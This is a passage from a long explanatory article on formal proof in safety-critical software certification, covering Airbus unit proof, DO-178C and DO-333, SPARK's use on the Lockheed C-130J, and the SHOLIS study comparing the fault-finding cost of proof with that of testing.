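Coverage was harder, because a proof does not exercise any code. An applicant still could not skip MC/DC and the weaker measures, because when tests leave code unexercised, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code is dead, meaning that nothing can ever reach it. A proof makes up for a missing test, since it covers every case of the property it establishes, but it doesn't reveal a missing requirement.

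Airbus answered the authorities by checking, partly by proof and partly by review, that each function's properties were complete. Souyris and colleagues called this the most complex case for certification, and in 2009 they were still looking for a similar argument for integration proof.

Unlike a test on the target computer, a proof about source code does not check the compiler's work. Qualifying the compiler took so much effort that companies rarely did it, according to Moy and Ledinot, so they examined its output instead. They could make this easier by banning language features that are hard to trace into object code, choosing compiler options that preserve the order of the program's steps, and using traceability studies from the compiler's vendor. Airbus analysed the generated object code and the effects of the compiler options it had chosen. Verified compilers, which come with a proof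 that they translate correctly, later offered an alternative.

Even with a proof, the applicant had to run the software on real hardware. Souyris and colleagues expected DO-178 always to require this, because somebody has to check that the program and the computer work together. This limited the savings from proof, since Airbus could drop the unit tests of a proved function but still had to build and maintain equipment for the integration tests.

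Some evidence suggests that the authorities were hard to persuade over the A380. Joyce wrote that convincing them was "apparently" not a trivial matter, even though DO-178B named formal methods as an alternative. His "apparently" indicates that he was reporting this second-hand, but he was well placed to hear about it because he belonged to the committee group on formal methods, as did two Airbus engineers. Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors included one of those engineers, confirm that unit proof diverged from DO-178B and that Airbus worked with the authorities to get it authorised. Neither account explains what the authorities objected to or how long the discussions took.

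Other manufacturers would have known that Airbus had obtained credit, but they would still have had to make their own case. Wiels's *Formal Methods in Aerospace* describes certification as a negotiation that takes place for each aircraft and runs throughout its development, with special points recorded in documents called Certification Review Items.

### What DO-178C and DO-333 changed

The committee that revised DO-178B first met in March 2005 and set up a subgroup on formal methods. The subgroup's members came from aircraft makers, including Airbus and Dassault, from suppliers of proof tools and from research laboratories. Officials from the American and European aviation authorities, the FAA and EASA, also took part, so regulators helped write the terms on which they would later accept proofs. RTCA and EUROCAE published the results in late 2011 as DO-178C and its supplement on formal methods,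 DO-333.

*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, had explained the draft of DO-333 a year earlier. Little changed for requirements, architecture and source code, because DO-178B already required reviews and analyses of these, and a formal analysis is one kind of analysis. The important change was to the verification of object code, for which DO-178B had accepted only tests. DO-333 allowed formal analysis to supply some of the evidence that object code met its high-level and low-level requirements and handled abnormal inputs. Tests remained mandatory, and Brown and colleagues expected them to remain the main way to verify object code.

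In return, the applicant had to meet several new objectives. The notation must have a mathematically defined meaning, and the method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The applicant must also state and justify every assumption. In principle, this filled the gap that DO-178B had left for proof tools, but Joyce wondered what an applicant could give an authority as objective evidence of soundness.

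A reviewer must check that a requirement translated from English into logic is a conservative representation of the original. Simplified models of a design must be conservative too. In Joyce's example, a controller switches power on when it receives input x and off when it receives z, but another input, y, can also switch the power on. If an engineer simplifies the model by leaving out y, and the model then implies that the power stays off after z until the next x, an analyst can prove something false about the real controller. A conservative model would allow the power to come on at any time after z, so it would support fewer conclusions, but all of them would be true.

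The applicant must also show that properties proved about the source code still hold for the object code. In place of structural coverage, DO-333 has four objectives:

| Objective | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| Coverage of each requirement | The analysis covers every case, and someone has verified the assumptions behind it |
| Completeness of the requirements | They give an output for every input condition, and input conditions for every output |
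| No unintended data flow | Outputs depend only on the inputs that the requirements allow |
| No extraneous code | Every piece of code traces back to a requirement |

These closely resemble what Airbus had done for unit proof, which is unsurprising given the subgroup's membership. An applicant who cannot show that the requirements are complete must still measure structural coverage.

Developers must search for extraneous code through review or non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot explain that computability theory rules out a tool that finds all such code without raising too many false alarms to be usable, and DO-178C does not allow a tool that misses some. Wiels (2014) recalls in *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* that the subgroup even debated whether developers needed to remove dead code from a proved program. Code that never runs cannot make a proved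 function misbehave, so the rule may force developers to fix something harmless.

A less visible provision probably has a greater effect on cost. The subgroup concluded that, for the time being, developers could practically establish coverage of a software component by formal analysis or by tests, but not by a combination of the two. Joyce explained that if a developer uses any testing to show that the component's object code complies with its requirements, conventional structural coverage applies. A developer who proves 19 of a function's 20 properties and tests the last one may therefore still have to do much of the work that the proofs were meant to save.

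### One function by both routes

DO-333 includes a worked example of unit proof with Caveat. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, a booklet from a company that sells tools for the Ada language, translates it into SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for proof. The function checks that a zone of flash memory contains the value 0xFF (255 in decimal) throughout. In AdaCore's version the zone has 1,024 words. Simplified, the code does this:

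```
result = OK;  failure = NO_ERROR;
for k = 0 to 1023:
    if zone[k] != 0xFF:
        result = NOT_OK;  failure = FLASH_2;  stop;
```

A tester would start with a zone full of 0xFF, expecting OK, and a zone with one wrong word, expecting NOT_OK. The if-statement has a single condition, and the two tests make it both true and false, so they are enough for MC/DC. Because they run on the target, they also check the compiler and the processor.

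If the programmer had ended the loop at 1022, both tests would still pass unless the tester had put the wrong word in the last place. MC/DC does not require that placement, just as it did not require the boundary test for the mistyped limiter.

For the proof, an engineer writes a postcondition with two cases. In the first, every word is 0xFF, the result is OK and there is no error. In the second, some word differs, the result is NOT_OK and the failure is FLASH_2. The loop invariant is that every word checked so far is 0xFF and the result is still OK. If the loop runs to the end, the invariant covers all 1,024 words, which gives the first case. If the loop stops early, it has found a wrong word, which gives the second case. With the faulty limit of 1022, the invariant would not cover the last word and the proof would fail. AdaCore's tools proved the correct version, including the invariant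 and the absence of indexing errors.

The developer could not yet claim credit, because the other objectives remain. The two cases cover all inputs and do not overlap, since either every word is 0xFF or some word is not. But the full program returns a failure record with five fields, and AdaCore's postcondition constrains only one of them. When the check fails, the code stores the faulty word and the expected value in other fields, but a version that stored wrong values there would still satisfy the postcondition. A reviewer would have to notice this and extend the postcondition. Structural coverage would not reveal the error either, because the tests would execute those assignments whatever they stored. A tester would find the error only by comparing every field with its expected value.

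Data flow is easy to check here because the contract specifies the memory zone as the only outside data that the function may read. The tools confirmed that the function reads no other outside data. A person checks for extraneous code by reading the program.

AdaCore calls the preservation of properties in object code "an open topic". One of its suggestions uses the fact that SPARK postconditions are executable. The developer can compile them into the program as run-time checks and run the integration tests once with the checks switched on. If no check fails, the compiler has probably translated the function correctly. These tests are necessary anyway, so the idea does not cancel the saving. But they cover only some inputs, and, as with the NLR team's instrumented code, the program tested is not quite the program that flies.

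AdaCore's translation, a teaching example that no aircraft depends on, also shows why runs on real hardware matter. It treats the zone as 32-bit words and compares each with 0xFF, but erased flash memory normally reads as all ones, which is 0xFFFFFFFF in a 32-bit word. If the requirement refers to erased memory, the proved function would reject a correctly erased zone, and one run on a real board would reveal the error. The proof tools could not detect this mismatch because it lies between the specification and the hardware.

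A trial on real avionics code illustrates both the completeness objective and the problem of partial success. ESG, a medium-sized company near Munich, had written software for a sensor on a military helicopter, and the German military authority had accepted it at Level D in 2014. Dordowsky (2015) then translated the requirements of the software's temperature-monitoring functions into logic in *An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C*. One function sets a variable that records the sensor's working condition, but the requirements did not give its value in every case. The code correctly left the variable unchanged in the remaining cases, but code that set it to any other value would also have met the requirements. DO-333's completeness objective covers this kind of omission.

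The tool generated 265 verification conditions for three of the functions, and the prover established 243 of them, or 92 per cent. But each function had at least one condition left unproved. The tool could not process a fourth function because that function used non-standard C to reach the hardware. ESG was not seeking certification credit and ran out of time to investigate 15 of the failures. A company seeking credit would have had to justify every unproved condition in some other way or go back to tests with structural coverage.

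AdaCore's approach is to choose between proof and testing for each function. A proof about one function assumes only that the functions it calls meet their own contracts, and a developer can establish that by proof for some and by tests for others. This works best if the designers decide early which parts to prove.

### How often applicants use DO-333

There appears to be no public count of the projects that have received credit under DO-333, and no 2025 or 2026 source gives even a rough figure. Applicants negotiate with authorities aircraft by aircraft, so outsiders mostly learn of a case when a company chooses to publish it.

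The best-documented users, Airbus and Dassault, began before the supplement existed. Airbus used unit proof. From 2004, Dassault experimented with formal verification of flight-control software for its Falcon business jets. It wanted to show that abnormal inputs could not violate a few hundred assertions, most of them limits on the range of a variable. According to Moy and Ledinot, abstract interpretation, an automatic analysis that over-approximates everything a program can do, proved about 85 per cent of the assertions, and program proof dealt with the rest. An expert took roughly a month to set up the analysis, which then saved Dassault about a month of work on each software release. The comparison is with manual analysis because Dassault had never checked these assertions by testing.

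Newcomers had fewer examples to follow. *DO 333 case studies*, a report published by NASA, applied three kinds of formal analysis to a flight guidance system to show what the evidence might look like, but did not attempt a complete certification. When AdaCore promoted its 2014 version of SPARK to the avionics industry, it acknowledged that adoption was only beginning and that many people did not know how to present formal methods to the authorities. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems later reported that the FAA and EASA had discussed the alternatives to coverage and the preservation of properties for "future applicants" using SPARK. This suggests that regulators were willing to consider the approach, but it doesn't show that anyone had yet obtained credit that way.

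## Was the Lockheed C-130J's software proved correct, and what did later checks find?

In the mid-1990s, Lockheed wrote most of the mission computer software for its C-130J transport in SPARK. Praxis, the British firm that sold the SPARK tools, presented the result as evidence that formal methods save money. However, Lockheed used only flow analysis, not proof, when it took the software through its most expensive certification tests. British engineers did proofs afterwards, but the published accounts do not say how much of the code those proofs covered.

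### SPARK and its tools

Most programming languages leave the meaning of some statements open. The Ada standard, for example, lets a compiler choose the order in which it evaluates the parts of an expression, and whether to pass a procedure the caller's variable or a copy. In *Correctness By Construction*, Amey (2002) explains that SPARK's designers wanted the source code alone to determine what a program does. A new language could have achieved this, but Amey's favourite example, Newspeak, had no compiler on sale, no textbook and no programmers to hire. The designers therefore restricted Ada. Every SPARK program is also a legal Ada program, so any standard Ada compiler will accept it.

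SPARK leaves out unrestricted tasking (parts of a program that run at the same time), recursion, and the allocation of new memory while the program runs. Without the last two, engineers can calculate in advance how much memory a program needs. SPARK also excludes any call whose result would depend on the compiler's choices, which rules out harmful aliasing. It keeps all of Ada's control structures and its packages, which group related data and procedures. SPARK's tools can check every rule of the language automatically, whereas Airbus had its reviewers look for aliasing in C by hand.

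SPARK also adds annotations, which are comments that begin with `--#`. The compiler ignores them, but the SPARK tools compare them with the code. The limiter from the first section would look like this:

```
procedure Limit (X : in Integer; Y : out Integer)
--# derives Y from X;
--# post Y <= 10 and Y <= X and (Y = X or Y = 10);
is
begin
   if X > 10 then Y := 10; else Y := X; end if;
end Limit;
```

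The `derives` line is a flow annotation specifying that the final value of Y depends only on X. The `post` line is a proof annotation containing the postcondition. Programmers can write flow annotations without proof annotations.

Three tools do the checking. The Examiner checks that the code obeys SPARK's rules and that data flows as the `derives` lines state. If there is a postcondition, it can also generate verification conditions. The Simplifier tries to prove these automatically, and an engineer can try to prove the rest with the interactive Proof Checker or justify them in a written argument. The Examiner needs only the annotations of any procedures that the code calls, so programmers can run it before those procedures are finished.

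The Examiner's flow checks would miss the typo `X > 11` in the limiter, which would show up only when the postcondition could not be proved. A team can therefore write a whole program in SPARK and pass every flow check without proving anything about the values the program computes.

### From a table to a postcondition

Lockheed wrote its software requirements as tables, using a method called CoRE (Consortium Requirements Engineering) that builds on the work of the computer scientist David Parnas. Martin Croxford of Praxis and James Sutton of Lockheed explained how to prove code against such a table in a 1995 conference paper, *Breaking Through the V and V Bottleneck*, which Praxis later attached to a sales brochure, Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK*. Their example has three inputs, i1, i2 and i3, and divides the range of each into two subranges:

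| i1 | i2 | i3 | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| any | any | 3.1 | f1(i1, i2, i3) |
| any | 2.1 | 3.2 | f2(i1, i2) |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | f3(i3) |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | f4(i1, i3) |

Three inputs with two subranges each make eight combinations. The first row covers four of them, the second covers two, and the last two rows cover one each, so every combination has exactly one required output.

To get the postcondition, an engineer turns each row into an implication and joins the four with "and". The third row becomes "if i1 is in 1.1, i2 is in 2.2 and i3 is in 3.2, then Output = f3(i3)". The code, slightly simplified, is shorter than the table:

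```
if    i3 in 3.1 then Output := f1(i1, i2, i3);
elsif i2 in 2.1 then Output := f2(i1, i2);
elsif i1 in 1.1 then Output := f3(i3);
else                 Output := f4(i1, i3);
```

The program reaches the third branch only after the tests on i3 and i2 have failed, so that branch tests only i1. The proof has to show that omitting the other tests there is safe.

The Examiner generates 11 verification conditions for the procedure, and Croxford and Sutton print the one for the last branch. Its hypotheses are that each input lies in exactly one of its two subranges and that all three tests have failed. The Simplifier proves the condition without help by deriving all four implications from these hypotheses, with f4(i1, i3) in place of Output. The first three hold because their "if" parts are false (i3 is not in 3.1, i2 is not in 2.1 and i1 is not in 1.1). The fourth reduces to f4(i1, i3) = f4(i1,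 i3).

In the first branch, where the output is f1, the proof also depends on the subranges not overlapping. If i3 could be in both 3.1 and 3.2, the second row might also require f2. But no branch's proof depends on the subranges covering every value. Suppose the table left one value of i1 out of both 1.1 and 1.2. When i2 was in 2.2 and i3 in 3.2, the table would specify no output for that value, the code would output f4, and the proof would still succeed. Someone therefore has to check for gaps separately. Croxford and Sutton point out that the tabular layout makes such gaps easy to find, and Lockheed also had a tool that checked whether its requirements were well formed.

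They concede that the match between table and code is almost obvious in this example. In the real software, a single input might be a structured record that the code had to unpack, scale or limit first. The software still suited the method because it mostly moved data between the aircraft's devices. It had many inputs and outputs, but the relations between them were fairly simple and the functions were largely independent. This made it a favourable place to start, like the self-test code that Airbus chose for unit proof.

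### Why Lockheed adopted SPARK midway

The Hercules had been in production since 1955. For the C-130J, Lockheed kept the basic airframe but replaced the engines and avionics. Two mission computers ran the main program, and two other units held backup versions. This software totalled about 200,000 lines. Lockheed was funding the development itself and needed both civil and military approval, so it had a strong reason to keep verification costs down.

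Lockheed was partway through designing the software, and had already adopted its requirements tables and a set of code templates, when the British Ministry of Defence chose the aircraft. The ministry wanted extensive static analysis, which means examining code without running it. According to Praxis Critical Systems, Lockheed then approached several British verification companies, including Program Validation Limited, which had developed SPARK and later became part of Praxis. Lockheed extended its process so that programmers wrote in SPARK and ran the Examiner before compiling or testing their code.

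Switching to SPARK later might have gone badly. *Industrial Experience with SPARK* (Chapman, 2000) describes an unnamed control-system project that planned to test its code first and convert it to SPARK afterwards. The project's code generator had put all the data at a single global level, which is poor practice in SPARK, and some of its output broke the language's rules. Engineers had to change the code late in the project, progress slowed, and the integrated system did not meet its requirements. Chapman worked for Praxis, so he had no commercial reason to publicise a failure. He concluded that early adoption was among the most important factors in a successful SPARK project.

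### Flow analysis first, proof later

In the process Croxford and Sutton describe, programmers run flow analysis, embed the tables in the code as postconditions, prove the verification conditions, and only then compile and test. They add that on the C-130J, generating and automatically simplifying these conditions had "so far been straight-forward".

Chapman, by contrast, writes that Lockheed did no proof work before the MC/DC tests, although others "later performed" proof in the UK. By his account, Lockheed wrote about 80 per cent of the mission computer software in SPARK and applied flow analysis before final integration and testing. Praxis also described proof in its brochure as an activity "not originally performed by Lockheed".

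Dewi Daniels helped analyse the C-130J's software for the British firm Lloyd's Register, then spent six months at Lockheed working on the safety case. In *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, Daniels (2014) wrote that he believed "they" had proved the SPARK code against the tables. In *Thorough Test Suite?*, another discussion on the list, Daniels (2019) stated without qualification that somebody had formally verified the program with the Simplifier and the Proof Checker, but he did not say who or when.

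Chapman's version is the most credible because he was on a Praxis team that worked on the mission computer at Lockheed in late 1995, and his account went against his employer's interest in claiming that proof had come first. Croxford and Sutton presented their paper in 1995, when Lockheed was still adopting SPARK, so they were probably describing an intended process and some early trials. Praxis nevertheless reused one of the paper's conclusions in its brochure, under the heading "Lockheed on SPARK". In that passage Lockheed appears to call the technology for proving verification conditions "crucial" to the project, yet a few pages away the brochure includes the statement that Lockheed had not originally done any proof.

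There is also good evidence that the British proofs took place. Lusty (2014) recalled in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats* that about five years earlier his employer had sent him to Aerosystems International, a British contractor, to "repeat" the SPARK proofs against the tables for a new software release. Amey reports that Aerosystems could easily prove properties of the original SPARK code against Lockheed's specification, including the absence of run-time errors.

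None of these sources gives the number of verification conditions for the C-130J, or the shares that the tools proved and that engineers justified in writing. Chapman's paper does give such a number for SHOLIS, the naval helicopter-safety system. For the C-130J, the evidence supports only the claim that engineers in Britain proved at least some of the SPARK code against its tables after Lockheed had developed and tested it. About a fifth of the mission computer software was not in SPARK, and other suppliers had written programs for the aircraft in ordinary Ada, C and assembler.

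### What the 80 per cent saving measured

Because Lockheed changed its method midway, it had some faults on which to compare the two approaches. Amey gives a simplified version of one. A function had to decide whether an alarm bell should ring in the cockpit:

| Alert | Bell |
|---|---|
| Warning | rings |
| Caution | rings |
| Advisory | silent |

The programmer had handled "Warning" and "Advisory" but forgotten "Caution". For a caution, the function returned whatever byte happened to be in memory. The compiled program treated any byte other than zero as "true", so the bell usually rang, as it should. If all 256 values of a byte were equally likely, the bell would have stayed silent for only one caution in 256. A test of the faulty branch would almost always have passed.

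According to Amey, a week of testing failed to explain the fault, and SPARK analysis then located it in 20 minutes. Chapman reports 30 person-days on the test rig and about one person-hour with SPARK, for either the same incident or a very similar one. Flow analysis was enough because the variable had no value on one path. If the programmer had handled "Caution" but set the bell to stay silent, the Examiner would have reported no flow error.

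Faults of this kind are expensive during certification because engineers may have to repeat the tests after each correction. Most projects also have only one or two realistic copies of the target computer, so a large team has to queue for them. Lockheed reported that it had saved 80 per cent of its expected budget for MC/DC testing, and that its programmers wrote SPARK at close to their normal speed in Ada.

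Chapman credited the saving partly to SPARK and partly to Lockheed's mature development process, its formal requirements, and its ability to generate structural test cases directly from the requirements tables. Generating test cases this way could save a good deal of work in any programming language, since someone would otherwise have to devise them. In his view, SPARK's contribution was that the code reached MC/DC testing with less than a tenth of the faults normally expected in safety-critical software.

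Nobody published the hours or costs needed to divide the saving among these causes. The baseline also varies. Chapman compares the cost with Lockheed's expected budget, but Lockheed, quoted by Amey, said while testing was still under way that it cost "less than a fifth of the normal cost in industry". Whatever SPARK's share of the saving was, it came from flow analysis, since the proofs had not yet begun. The saving is therefore evidence for a well-defined language and early automatic checks, but it is little evidence about whether proof is worth its cost.

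Lockheed made larger claims at a workshop in 2000, saying that productivity on the C-130J had been four times that of earlier comparable programmes and had improved fourfold again on the C-27J, a smaller transport aircraft. Praxis Critical Systems multiplied the two figures and advertised a sixteenfold improvement. But Lockheed had reused some C-130J code on the C-27J, and reusing code raises productivity in any programming language.

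### Anomalies in British military avionics

The ministry's static analysis covered far more than the mission computer. Lloyd's Register and Aerosystems each examined about half of the C-130J's Level A and Level B software. Andy German, who led a group at the defence technology company QinetiQ that advised the ministry on certification, later published figures from analyses of this kind. The work first appeared as *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001). The better-known version is *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003), an article in the American defence journal CrossTalk.

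The systems ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and included flight controls, engine controls, fuel management and anti-skid brakes. German counted anomalies, meaning any discrepancy that the analysts recorded. Per thousand lines of code, he reported:

| Language | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| PL/M | not given | 20 | not given |
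| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 |
| Lucol | not given | 12.5 | not given |
| SPARK | not given | 4 | not given |

In both C and Ada, the best result came from code that a tool had generated automatically.

About 1 per cent of the anomalies had safety implications. German does not say whether that share was the same for every language. If it was, average Ada code contained one safety-related anomaly in 4,000 lines and SPARK code one in 25,000.

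Praxis advertised larger differences than these. Amey, citing the Aerosystems analysis, wrote that SPARK code had a tenth of the residual errors of full Ada, and Ada a tenth of those of C. In German's averages, SPARK is about six times better than Ada, and Ada is anywhere from barely better to nearly seven times better than C. Aerosystems examined only part of the software and may have counted differently, but neither tenfold difference appears in the published table.

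German also reported no discernible difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B. MC/DC is the main extra testing that DO-178B requires for Level A, and Amey thought the result raised "interesting questions" about whether it was effective. German concluded that even the most extensive testing leaves behind anomalies that static analysis finds.

### Daniels's objections

Daniels had personally analysed the worst program in the table, the one with 500 anomalies per thousand lines of C. He recalled that the supplier had never developed safety-critical software before and had given the work to a single contractor. The design did not match the requirements, and the code did not match the design. The engineer who reviewed the program for certification rejected it, and Lockheed bought a replacement from another company. The program shows what an inexperienced supplier can deliver, but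 it never flew as approved software.

Daniels's most damaging objection is that the tight schedule made the analysts work while development was still going on, when most of the code they examined had not yet been through DO-178B verification. If so, German's comparison of Level A and Level B code is much weaker, because the two should look much alike before anyone has run the MC/DC tests that set them apart.

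Praxis had given the opposite order of events. According to the brochure, Aerosystems began its analysis after the aircraft was certified, and Amey wrote that the code it examined had already passed Level A. Records from the time support Daniels, at least for the half that Lloyd's Register examined. Granville, who worked at Lloyd's Register, wrote in *Goal directed approach for achievement of mission critical objectives* (1998) that the project aimed to find dangerous anomalies so that they could be resolved before the aircraft's first flight. Granville and Harrison wrote in *Use of Static Code Analysis to Support the Safety Certification* (1998) that the ministry would "shortly" take delivery.

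The objection may not invalidate every figure. Daniels conceded that some of the software might have completed the full process, and German does not say that all his data came from the C-130J. But German does not separate programs that had finished testing from those that had not, so readers cannot use the table to judge MC/DC. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, had cited the analysis on the mailing list as evidence that MC/DC can leave very high defect densities. After reading Daniels's reply, Thomas wrote in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019) that the article "certainly misled me".

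The analysts also recorded everything they noticed, in what Daniels remembers as about seven categories of anomaly, from a defect that could cause a catastrophe down to a spelling mistake in a document. A supplier with careless paperwork could therefore score worse than one with a dangerous fault. German's estimate that 1 per cent of the anomalies had safety implications is consistent with this, but he did not give that share for each language, which would be the most useful figure for a reader choosing one.

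SPARK's "average" of 4 came from a single program, the C-130J mission computer, so it doesn't support German's claim that SPARK "consistently" achieved this rate. The program also had several advantages besides its language, including formal requirements, an experienced developer and help from Praxis. Another contributor to *Thorough Test Suite?* asked whether SPARK was better or the programmers using it were.

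Lockheed's programmers had already used the Examiner to remove flow errors, which are among the faults that static analysts look for. Some of the gap may therefore come from when each program was analyzed. SPARK makes this early check practical, which is a real advantage, but the check could make the finished code look better in this count than it would in a count of, say, misunderstood requirements. The tools probably differed too, since Daniels and his colleagues used MALPAS, another British analysis tool, on the Ada, C and assembler programs.

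Suppliers varied so much that the best C program had half as many anomalies per thousand lines as the average Ada program. Daniels still thinks the data show that the SPARK program was cleaner than the average Ada program, Ada was cleaner on average than C, and generated code was cleaner than handwritten code. That seems right as a description of these programs, but the table can't be used to estimate reliably how much a given supplier would gain by changing language.

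Daniels helped develop the Examiner at Program Validation Limited and later worked for Praxis, so he had no obvious reason to criticize figures favorable to SPARK. But he was writing from memory some two decades later, and he dates the analysis to 1995 in one message and to about 1996 in another.

### Five lines a day

German put the productivity of formal code verification at around five lines per person-day. At that rate, 100,000 lines would take 20,000 person-days, or one engineer roughly 90 years.

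The analysts cannot have checked all the code at five lines a day. German gives the average cost of independent analysis as less than $13 million for an aircraft with about 500,000 lines of safety-critical code, or at most $26 a line. That leaves at most $130 for a day's work on five lines, so the analysts must have checked most of the code by cheaper methods, such as independent walkthroughs, in which people read through the code. German found that walkthroughs uncovered about 60 per cent of all anomalies and considered them the most effective technique.

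Praxis, however, stated that Aerosystems' work had shown SPARK proof to be cheaper than the other forms of static analysis. Amey makes a narrower claim, that SPARK proof was cheaper than semantic analysis of code in other languages. In semantic analysis, a tool works out a formula for the outputs on each path through the code, and a person then compares these formulas with the written requirements. German confirms that semantic analysis cost more per anomaly found than any other part of static analysis. With SPARK and a requirements table, the Simplifier could do much of the comparison automatically.

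Both statements may therefore be true. German gives the figure of five lines a day in a general description of the technique and does not say which language or tools it refers to. The work would have been slow if the analysts had to write a formal specification for code someone else had already finished, or translate that code into a form their tool accepted. MALPAS, for instance, did not support pointers, so analysts first had to rewrite any C program that used them. On the C-130J, Lockheed had already produced the tables and written the code in a language suited to proof, and Praxis's comparison probably leaves out that work. Praxis was also selling the method, and it did not publish the number of hours spent.

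Lusty's experience in about 2009 suggests how much the proof work depended on the code staying in SPARK. The new release of the mission computer software was still in Ada, but its programmers had used features outside the SPARK subset, particularly in the operator interfaces. Lusty spent much of his time writing "shadow" versions of these parts in SPARK. He then added annotations to help the Simplifier and used the Proof Checker on whatever remained. Those proofs applied to the real program only as far as the shadow versions matched it. He found no functional defects, called the work "very labour intensive", and thought that writing the software in SPARK from scratch would have been quicker.

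## Did proof find faults more cheaply than testing?

Nobody published the hours engineers spent proving the C-130J's software, or the number of faults their proofs found. Praxis recorded both on another 1990s project, the Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS). SHOLIS is shipborne equipment, not avionics, and advises the crew on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. Praxis wrote its software for the Ministry of Defence under the 1991 edition of Def Stan 00-55, the standard that made proof compulsory.

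*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) compared the faults found in each phase of the project with the effort that phase took. Three of the four authors worked for Praxis, which sold the SPARK tools, and the fourth for the University of York. Their figures make a strong case for proofs about the specification and a much weaker one for proofs about the code.

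### From English requirements to proved code

SHOLIS holds a database of limits, each for one operation and one type of helicopter. It continually compares sensor readings with the limits the crew has selected and raises an alarm when conditions go outside them. A false alarm is dangerous too, because it could prevent a helicopter from landing safely.

The requirements contained more than 4,000 statements in English. Engineers turned them into a specification of about 300 pages in English and Z, a notation based on set theory and logic for describing a system's state and the operations that change it. A design document then added details such as scheduling and software architecture, and programmers wrote the code in SPARK.

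The first proofs were about the Z specification. An engineer worked out the precondition for each of the 14 top-level operations. This takes some effort, because a single Z formula describes everything about an operation, and it may not be obvious from the formula when the operation is possible. Suppose an operation adds 1 to a counter, and an invariant elsewhere in the specification keeps the counter at 100 or below. At 100, no new value satisfies both the operation and the invariant, so the operation has a hidden precondition that the counter is below 100. If the crew can trigger the operation at any time, the specification is missing a case for when the counter is at 100.

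The engineers also proved that a valid starting state existed and that the system gave the right warning. The warning proof covered three operations in sequence: reading the sensors, comparing the readings with the limits, and producing the output. The engineers wrote about 150 Z proofs, which filled some 500 pages. The proofs gave the main steps on paper, with a tool to expand the definitions, so people had to check them by reading.

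For the safety-critical code, engineers translated the Z into SPARK preconditions and postconditions. King and colleagues acknowledge that this translation could look like a weak link, but they report very few errors in it. SPARK's tools then generated the verification conditions. The less critical code got no functional proof, so the team used flow analysis to show that it could not interfere with critical data. Because a crash or an endless loop anywhere would still stop the whole program, the team also justified the termination of every loop and proved all the code free of run-time errors.

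The project took 19 person-years. The program had 13,000 lines of declarations and 14,000 lines of statements, and the proofs needed another 20,000 lines of annotations. Of about 9,000 verification conditions, 3,100 concerned functional and safety properties and 5,900 concerned run-time errors. The Simplifier proved 6,800 automatically, including 84 per cent of the run-time conditions, which implies only about 60 per cent of the others. Engineers proved nearly all the rest with the interactive Proof Checker. The exceptions were conditions that depended on missing hardware descriptions, and a few laborious ones about code that mirrored code already proved.

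### Faults and effort by phase

*Fault Breakdown* lists each phase's share of the faults and of the effort. The last column gives the ratio of the two for the phases whose main purpose was to find faults.

| Phase | Faults found (%) | Effort (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3.25 | 5 | |
| Z proof | 16 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| High-level design | 1.5 | 2 | |
| Detailed design, code and informal test | 26.25 | 17 | |
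| Unit test | 15.75 | 25 | 0.6 |
| Integration test | 1.25 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Code proof | 5.25 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| System validation test | 21.5 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| Acceptance test | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Other, such as management and training | 8 | 32 | |

The team counted 330 faults in all. If a year has 220 working days, Z proof took about two person-days for each fault it found, system validation about six, code proof 11 and unit testing 20.

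Chapman, one of the paper's four authors, later claimed that proving the Z and the code had uncovered faults much more cheaply than testing had. This is true of the two kinds of proof combined, which found 21 per cent of the faults for 7 per cent of the effort. But nearly all the advantage comes from proving the Z. Code proof found 1.17 per cent of the faults for each 1 per cent of the effort, and the four kinds of testing together found 1.07 per cent. Code proof found only about 17 faults, and with two fewer it would have done no better than testing as a whole.

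An earlier version of the paper, *The Value of Verification* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 1999), gives slightly different percentages and counts as a fault any error that required a change, even a clerical one. The 2000 version counts only errors that could have led to a fault in the delivered system. It is also more cautious, saying that the figures "appear to show" the superiority of Z proof, where the 1999 version says they "clearly show" it.

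### What kinds of fault each phase found

King and colleagues sorted 32 of the faults that came from working out preconditions in Z:

| Fault in the specification | Number |
|---|---|
| Two parts of an operation contradicted each other, or an operation contradicted an invariant | 11 |
| A case was missing | 7 |
| The specification described the wrong behaviour | 6 |
| The specification did not record that one action had to come before another | 4 |
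| The specification left the new value of some variable open | 4 |

In about four of the contradictions, the invariant was too strong because its author had overlooked a legitimate situation in which it would not hold. A programmer implementing such a specification would have had to violate one part of it to satisfy another.

System validation, which tests the complete system, found more faults than any other test phase. A large share of these came from mistakes in the requirements or in their translation into Z. Code proof can't find such faults, because the code did what the Z specification required and the specification itself was wrong.

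Code proof mostly revealed subtle run-time errors, such as an overflow that could happen only in very unlikely circumstances. It also revealed one serious bug that unit testing and informal testing had missed. The proof of the safety properties required certain invariants to hold on every pass through the program's main loop, and the engineers found a path that broke one. Once they understood the bug, a developer put the system into a clearly invalid state by pressing a few buttons at the test installation.

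Unit and integration tests found faults that could have appeared in realistic use. Some were in two small but critical calculations with fractions. SPARK's proof rules could not be used to reason precisely about rounding, so no proof could have found these faults, and the team checked the accuracy of the calculations by hand. Caveat, used at Airbus, had a similar weakness with floating-point numbers.

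### How far the comparison holds

SHOLIS was a commercial project, and nobody built a second version without proofs to compare it with. King and colleagues say that they cannot determine the absolute effect of any activity, and that one project with 330 faults isn't conclusive. They base their conclusions on engineering judgement.

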